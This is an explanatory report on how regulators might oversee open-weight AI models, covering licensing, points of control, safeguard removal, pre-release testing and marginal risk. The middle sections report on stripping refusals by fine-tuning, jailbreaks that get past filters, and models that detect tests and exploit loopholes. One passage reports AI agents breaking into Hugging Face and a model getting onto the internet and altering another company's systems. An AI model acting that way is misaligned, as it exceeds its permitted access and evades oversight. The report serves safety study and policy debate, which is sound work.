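# Regulatory scrutiny of open-weight AI models: the case for extra oversight and the politics of control and access

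## What open-weight models are and where regulators can act

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service, such as a chatbot or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of some of their models, while Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service. Open-weight and closed models do much the same work but differ in who controls them after release, and governments are now deciding whether that difference calls for different rules.

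### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that a model learns from its mistakes on a huge stock of examples, as an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve later outputs. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file that can be copied like any other. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external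 hard drive.

Running a model means sending each input through the weights to compute an output, a step called inference. For a model of K3's size, this takes what the blog Interconnected called "considerable" computing resources. Few small firms own machines this powerful, though they can rent them. Smaller models need far less computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how compression packs capabilities that once required a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware.

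Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. A hospital could train a general model on a large set of radiological images for a small fraction of the cost of the original training. The same procedure can remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model as they please, while some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, on their own machines and under their own terms. Most published variants of open models are made by fine-tuning. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count by the hosting site Hugging Face of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

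Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues report that DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on the reasoning outputs of its R1 model for about $10,000, excluding the cost of V3's original training. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so keeping a model closed does not fully protect it from imitation. Chinese developers face US accusations of distilling American models in this way.

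### From internal use to full release

Developers can choose among several levels of access to a model. The most closed option is to keep it for internal use, as Google did with Flamingo. Developers can also host a model and let customers use it through an application, as Midjourney does with its image generator, or through an API, sometimes with fine-tuning. Under a restricted download, only approved parties, such as vetted researchers, can get the weights. An open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, removes the need for approval. A full release adds the training data and code. The research collaboration BigScience published all of these for its model BLOOM, though with some restrictions on use.

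Many models move along this range over time. Moonshot AI offered K3 only through its own platform from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI helped to write, reports that the Chinese developer opened GLM-5.3 more slowly, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more widely through an API, and finally by publishing the weights. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the moment when the weights become public.

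### The dispute over "open source"

Developers and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The term comes from software, where the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the best-known definition. Its October 2024 definition for AI requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight releases don't meet this definition because their developers withhold the data and the training code.

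The data clause in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* is a compromise. It requires a full description of the training data and whatever data the developer can lawfully share, on the stated grounds that nobody can freely distribute all raw data. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay instead asks for either the training data or a thoroughly documented, auditable account of it, and calls releasing only the weights "open distribution".

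Commercial restrictions, such as those in the licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, are the other point of dispute. The licence lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, subject to two conditions. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Interconnected pointed out that almost every cloud platform reselling models exceeds the revenue limit for the separate agreement. Large hosts therefore need permission, which violates the first of the four freedoms. Moonshot does not claim otherwise, and Willison observed that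 the company consistently writes "open weight".

These conditions protect Moonshot's income. The licence's only requirement on misuse is that users comply with applicable law, so a restrictive licence is not evidence of a cautious release. The open-source label still matters legally because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they are monetised, as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes.

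Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, reject the division of AI systems into open and closed. A developer can open each component of a system to a different degree, including its hardware, data, code, weights and operating records. This is surely the right view for questions of transparency or competition, but the weights matter most for control after release. Someone who has them can start work the same day, while someone who has only the training data must still pay to train a model.

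### The points of control

Many parties are involved in making and using an AI model, from the chip manufacturer to the user, and regulators can set rules for any of them.

| Point of control | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export rules limit who can train and serve it | Same for training; chips also limit who can run the largest models |
| Training | Duties above a compute threshold | Same for the first developer; later modifiers may fall below the threshold |
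| Decision to release | Tests before launch; the developer can still withdraw the model | Tests before launch; the developer's last chance to hold it back |
| Hosting sites | No public copies to remove | A site can delete or restrict its own copies; others remain |
| Cloud providers | Can cut off the developer or a customer | Can cut off customers who rent machines; private hardware is out of reach |
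| Deployers | Depend on the developer's continued service and terms | Choose their own filters and monitoring, subject to licence and law |
| Users | Developer can monitor, limit and ban accounts | Developer sees nothing on private copies; laws against harmful acts still apply |

How a model is released makes little difference to rules on chips and training, since both come before release. Existing rules on training use thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order that President Trump later revoked required reports above 10^26. Ansari lists several ways around such thresholds. A model designed to use more computation on each answer might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to match one trained with 10^26. A developer can also fine-tune a model that somebody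 else trained, which anyone can do when the weights are published.

A developer can withdraw a closed model after release, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, which could not be rolled back in the same way. Governments can also force closed models offline. An export-control order from the US Commerce Department on 12 June 2026 took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Such an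 order could not have disabled copies of an open-weight model already on other people's machines.

A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. In the industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published, opponents of restriction acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" but still argue against prohibition.

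Some control remains with parties other than the developer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control, but warn that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. The permissive licences on many open models also leave little legal room to limit their use, a problem that *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines.

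Cloud providers have more power than hosting sites over anyone without their own hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for them: securing models against theft, keeping records of computing use, verifying who customers are and what they do, and refusing service to those who break the rules. Billing and hardware data could probably show whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computation the work takes, but would not show what data the customer trained on or whether a particular safety test took place. Ansari objects that oversight built on the large clouds misses open-weight models running elsewhere. How much it misses probably depends on model size, since a small model can run on a laptop but one as large as K3 has few places to run outside a data centre.

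Developers don't have complete control over closed models either. Customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models, and anyone who stole the weights could use the model without any supervision by the developer. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft.

### Forms of scrutiny

"Scrutiny" covers several kinds of rule, which affect open developers to very different degrees. Disclosure rules require a developer to report facts such as training compute, data sources, test results or serious incidents. Testing rules require a search for dangerous capabilities, usually before release. The United States runs a voluntary review of this type that apparently excludes open-weight models, an omission MacCarthy (2026) criticizes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

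Licensing here means requiring developers to get the government's permission to build or release a model, as distinct from copyright terms like Moonshot's. Liability rules determine who pays after harm occurs, and they can apply to companies other than developers. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the Trump administration was considering an order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

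Trade controls restrict exports or dealings with named foreign companies. The US Entity List, for example, can require a licence for transactions with a listed firm. US export rules exempt software already in wide circulation, according to a Harvard Law Review essay, and published weights may well qualify. Procurement rules are the mildest form of restriction because they bind only the government's own purchases and systems. Sharma writes that every restriction on Chinese models Congress has enacted so far is a procurement rule, including an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

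A rule that applies equally to all developers can still amount to a ban on open-weight models if open developers cannot comply with it. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties that continued after a model's release. Nobel and colleagues argue that no open-weight frontier developer could have met them, because nobody can patch or police copies on other people's machines.

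What triggers a duty therefore matters a good deal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that policymakers have often used training compute as a stand-in for capability or risk. Training compute is the same whether or not the developer publishes the weights. MacCarthy wants the same tests for open and closed models. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* favours rules based on evidence of specific risks and opposes treating openness as the problem. Tse and colleagues would keep capability as the trigger but set a lower threshold for open-weight models, because these lack the safeguards a host can add. Bengio and colleagues record proposals both for special requirements on some open-weight models and for special exemptions.

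Suppose two models show the same dangerous capabilities in testing, but one developer plans to host its model and the other plans to publish the weights. Should the law demand more of the second developer because the release is open, or should each developer's obligations depend only on its model's capabilities?

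## The argument that open release needs extra oversight

Those who would demand more of the developer that publishes its weights start from the loss of control after release. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI models can materially help people cause mass harm.
2. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards cheaply.
3. The developer cannot see or stop the misuse of a downloaded copy.
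4. Nobody can undo a release or reliably patch the copies.
5. The last effective check on such a model therefore comes before release.

Premise 1 is about what a model can do and is equally true of closed and open models. Premises 2 to 4 describe what changes when a developer publishes the weights. The argument therefore applies only to dangerous models whose weights can be downloaded, and not, for example, to a small open model that translates menus.

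### Premise 1: some models can help cause mass harm

Biological weapons are the usual example. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes warnings of this kind from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern.

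However, "could not rule out" is a much weaker claim than "can". Most of the evidence comes from written tests rather than attempts at the real task, and some of these tests are poor. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on one widely used set of four-option questions about hazardous biology, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Even a good score shows only that a model contains some of the knowledge an attacker would need.

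The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent. In late October 2026, after a wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise. But the disclosures alone don't show whether open or closed models found the flaws, and defenders look for flaws too.

The programmer who blogs as antirez accepts that AI may soon be very dangerous but denies that today's open models pose that kind of danger in fields like biology. This is the best reply to the premise, but it depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and most estimates put that gap at months. If progress continues, the reply will not hold for long, so the premise is probably stronger for the next few generations of open models than for the current one.

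### Premise 2: anyone can remove the safeguards cheaply

Most large developers train their open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also publish separate filters. Someone who runs the model privately can leave the filters out. Removing the trained refusals takes more work, but others have often done it already. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

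Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how general the problem is by subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. They scored how fully and convincingly the altered models answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general ability, since an attacker has little use for a model that answers every request but is no longer capable. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. These models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but preliminary runs on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, so a company adapting a model to its own business can damage them by accident.

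People who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI made this point after finding that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hostile prompts better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

Closed models are hardly secure either. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Fine-tuning can strip their safeguards too, as noted earlier, and MacCarthy concludes that developers should not leave safeguards out just because they can be removed. That is right, but a company that discovers a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) can block it and ban the account, whereas someone with a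 stripped copy of an open-weight model can keep using it, and it will hardly ever refuse.

### Research on safeguards that last

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Some researchers try to make the refusals harder to remove, and others try to keep that knowledge out of the published model.

Attempts to harden the refusals themselves, known as tamper-resistant training, have gone badly so far. Hossain and colleagues examined a published model that its makers had hardened with a method called TAR. The hardening cut the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but before any attack the hardened model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, against 0.45 for the original, partly because some answers were in the wrong format. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defences to four open-weight models and attacked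 each combination at three intensities. All 72 defended runs left the model more harmful than it was at release. There were partial successes, as one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout and some attacks also damaged the model's abilities.

According to Zloczower and colleagues, the defences fail because the defender acts once, before release, and has to guess how hard an attacker will try, while the attacker can keep trying afterwards. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. When other researchers test the defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

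Keeping the knowledge out of the training data has worked better. *Deep Ignorance*, an account of the project by EleutherAI, the nonprofit that led it, starts from the intuition that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help with a subject it wasn't trained on. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with the same design but different data. A keyword search flagged documents that might bear on biological threats. In one version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9% of the total. In another, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

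The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the stricter version of the biological test, where the model could not compare the possible answers, they scored no better than chance. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either.

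This is the best published result on durable safeguards, but it has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a determined group could go much further. The models were also tiny by current standards; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. And a filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence helped with this, but nothing they tried withstood hostile fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

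Researchers disagree about how much the supplied passages matter. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the dangerous text for the model, a person could use the same tool without the model. Casper and colleagues are less reassured. They point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do and that the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test on large models.

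OpenAI had less success with data filtering. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts, and found no substantial difference in biology. Halving the data may leave a model enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter a great deal, and complain that developers publish too few of them for a proper comparison.

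A newer method, called GRAM, separates the dangerous knowledge instead of discarding it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, throughout the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology texts, for example, the training procedure freezes the general weights some or all of the time, so most of the learning goes into the virology module. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from those texts.

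The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, with little effect on general performance. It also resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did, whereas fine-tuning restored almost all the knowledge that a rival method had tried to erase after training. With four modules, one training run yields sixteen possible versions of the model. A developer could in principle publish a version without the sensitive modules and offer the full one to vetted users on its own servers. AE Studio advertises that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the work as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

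GRAM is still far from practical use. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not tried the method at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model, and the experiments measured how well the models predict text, not their performance on real tasks. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found that removal became more effective as models grew, but only relative to an unrestricted model of the same size. The risk of misuse depends on a model's absolute ability, and the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to have lost.

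Some harmful knowledge may be inseparable from useful knowledge. A model that can find a flaw in a program to fix it can also find one to exploit, and Casper and colleagues list the filtering of such intertwined skills among their 16 open problems. They also ask how to filter many languages at once, and whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. The premise that anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards holds for refusals. It may prove false for knowledge of biological weapons if filtering works at scale, but there is little reason yet to expect filtering to work for hacking.

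### Premises 3 and 4: no monitoring and no recall

After an open release, a developer cannot monitor or withdraw private copies of the model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes these options as "lost permanently". The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want the unsafe version can keep using it.

Researchers would like to be able to track copies of open-weight models. Developers can hide an identifying mark, or watermark, in a model's weights, but Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make current watermarks undetectable. Existing methods would need millions of pairwise comparisons to work out which models descend from which on a site the size of Hugging Face. After an attack, investigators might therefore struggle to establish which model the attacker used, let alone who had altered it.

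The permanence is also part of the appeal. AISI notes that open weights give users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A hospital that has validated a model for its own records wants that stability. If a developer could remotely disable a dangerous copy, it could also disable the hospital's copy.

Few people dispute these facts, and the strongest reply is that closed models are not under control either. In antirez's view, the first serious accident will very likely happen inside a leading laboratory, during the testing of a model that nobody outside has seen. Incidents in summer 2026 support this view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and MacCarthy describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, then a closed model, got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August,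 weeks after it began selling the model.

The other half of this reply is that closed weights can be stolen. antirez points out that a single employee with access and the wrong goals could leak them. The public would then face the same risk as after an open release, but without any warning and perhaps from a more capable model. This is a good argument for guarding closed weights and for supervising tests inside laboratories. It doesn't make open release safer, though, because anyone who wants published weights can get them, while closed weights may never leak.

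Antirez adds that open models come out only after testing, and after similarly capable models have been available as services for a while. Such services often do come first, although Moonshot's own service had offered K3 for just 11 days when the company published the weights. Whether the claim about testing holds depends on what developers test.

### Premise 5: the last check comes before release

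Release ends the developer's own ability to prevent harm, but hosting sites, cloud providers and people who have nothing to do with AI can still get in a misuser's way. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, which would hinder an attacker whatever model they had used.

It is less clear whether checks before release work. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing has become more difficult, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the test. Open-weight models pose a further problem for testers, because the main concern is modified versions rather than the published one. Someone will have removed the refusals from these versions and may have trained them further in a dangerous subject.

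OpenAI tried to address this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. For biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get otherwise.

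Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training technology to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed the attackers would be a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Refusals fell almost to zero with no loss of ability. In biology, the altered model did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below "High", on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's R1 by about 3 to 5 points. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and in simulated networks neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints.

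OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights after its internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and simple tools, so real attackers might get further. They also did not give the rival open models the same treatment, which makes the comparison less exact. They warn against looking only at marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already available. A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out.

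The independent evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR was satisfied on five of the six it considered urgent. The sixth asked OpenAI to state clearly what would make a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, registered in advance, but did not share them. The thresholds matter because o3, the model used for comparison, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, falling short only on finding errors in laboratory protocols. Without them, an outsider can't judge how close either model came to "High".

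The review was also narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report, could suggest only steps that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and did not consider whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI's tests also assumed a limited attacker. They did not cover METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on, even though people build on one another's open-weight models.

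Despite its faults, this is the fullest public example of such a test, and few developers have followed it. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation, while hundreds of gpt-oss versions without safeguards appeared online. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the gpt-oss report included tests of deliberately altered versions. Some developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

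Governments have begun to provide some of this oversight. In July 2026, British and American officials examined Kimi K3 after Moonshot launched it as a service but before the company published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but that its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with such tasks. TechInformed adds that the evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. The comparison therefore covers what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Moonshot published the weights as planned.

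Nobody has yet settled what a proper test should include. Casper and colleagues ask which modifications testers should try, since a model can withstand one and fail under another. They also ask how anyone could examine the many thousands of variants already online, and add that private companies have limited reason to pay for the research. A company that tests altered versions of its model pays for the work and may find grounds for delay, while a rival that skips the tests can release immediately.

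### Stricter testing or a ban

These premises support the conclusion that testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones with the same capabilities, because a developer cannot correct a misjudged open-weight release. The tests should cover what the model can do without its refusals and after further training. For the two developers imagined earlier, whose models are equally dangerous, a duty to test could thus begin at the same level of capability, but the one planning to release its weights would have more to test and less room for error.

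Extra oversight of open releases is no reason to relax oversight of closed developers. A closed model needs scrutiny before it has any customers, because of the accidents during internal testing and the chance of a leak.

It also doesn't follow that governments should forbid open release. Justifying a ban would require claims beyond the five premises, above all that the model enables serious harm beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. Open release also has benefits that count against a ban. AISI's own Model Transparency team does safety research that requires access to weights. In cybersecurity, antirez argues that open-source maintainers outside the special access programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers adapt whatever open models they can get. A ban would also have to keep the weights from those attackers, not just from law-abiding companies.

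MacCarthy calls a general ban "a terrible idea" but would outlaw individual models that fail a safety assessment. The premises partly support his position. If tests show that an altered version of a model would give novices serious help with a biological weapon, the developer has a strong reason to hold back the weights, because it cannot recall them after release. It could still filter the training data and retrain the model, or offer the model only as a service. If the tests show that the model would not give such help, the argument gives no reason to stop the release.

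## How much risk an open release adds

A model that helps a novice with a dangerous task adds little danger if the novice could already get the same help from a search engine or an older model. Much of the dispute over open weights is therefore about marginal risk. For one kind of harm over a fixed period, say a crippling cyberattack on a hospital network within the next year, marginal risk is the difference between two probabilities:

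marginal risk = P(harm if the developer publishes the weights) − P(harm if it does not)

If the chance of such an attack is 3.5% with the release and 3% without it, the release adds half a percentage point. Comparing harms of different sizes also requires multiplying each probability by the damage.

The probability of harm without the release is hard to estimate because it depends on what would happen instead. The developer might shelve the model or sell it as a service, and a competitor might publish a similar one the following week. The marginal risk is different in each case, and people who disagree about it often have different alternatives in mind.

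### A framework in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for assessing marginal risk, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. Most of the 25 authors were academics, though some worked for organisations with a stake in open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

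1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it, including technical defences and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

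Steps 3 and 5 are easy to neglect. Email filters, for example, catch many fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes convincing scams may do less harm than its output suggests.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, phishing, disinformation and sexual images of children. Six of the seven left the analysis incomplete, so none of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, though their conclusions may still be right.

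The researchers also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. They considered the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. Closed image generators can at least enforce rules against such pictures.

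The finding on security flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but the evidence on hacking below suggests they are much less safe to make now.

The framework's inventors acknowledge that it doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of a release and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take over. If step 4 turns up no good evidence either way, a supporter of open release will conclude that nobody has demonstrated a marginal risk, while a cautious regulator will object that there could still be one. The framework can't settle which side bears the burden of proof, and for harms as grave as a pandemic, that choice may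 decide the outcome.

### Small additions that accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases in risk add up, a point OpenAI's researchers raised when they tested gpt-oss. Each release becomes part of what is "already available", so the next one is judged against a higher baseline.

Suppose the chance of a certain attack is 1% a year, and each of ten successive releases raises it by 2% of its previous level. The first release raises the chance to 1.02%, the second to 1.0404%, and the tenth to about 1.22%. Together, the releases add about 0.22 percentage points, a 22% increase in risk, though none adds more than 0.024 points. A regulator that blocked only releases that raised the risk by 5% or more would have approved all ten.

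One remedy is to fix the baseline, for instance by comparing every new model with what was available on a set date. But the tenth developer would then be blamed for the previous nine releases, and holding back the tenth model would not undo them.

The right baseline probably depends on who is deciding. A single developer controls only its own release and can reasonably ask what that release would change, but a government makes rules for many developers. If two companies publish equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully argue that withholding its own model would have made no difference, since the other was available anyway. Withholding both, however, would have. A government with power over both companies should therefore compare a world with both models to a world with neither. If it can regulate only one of them, restraining that company has less benefit.

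The 2% figure is only an illustration, and the risk added would vary from release to release. Better defences could cancel some of the increases, while a model that crosses an important threshold could add far more risk than its predecessors. The objection shows that approving releases one by one can miss a large total increase, but not that the total is large.

### How far open models trail closed ones

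Closed models are part of the baseline too, since an attacker may be able to use one instead. Analysts usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score on some tests. Estimates for hacking come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index that combines many benchmarks, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on how long a task models can complete. CAISI compared Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with American models on both hacking and general ability.

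| Source | Published | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Several | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
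| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak cipher, at levels from technical novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The second was to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which required 32 steps and which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The network had no defenders responding to the attack, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-protected company.

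The open models were also cheaper. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models that AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro performed worse on this test, but at that price a criminal can afford many attempts, even if most of them fail.

Raschka's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, a closed model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only publicly available closed models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

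The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests, or that the questions end up in the training data. If so, estimates that rely on public benchmarks understate the lag.

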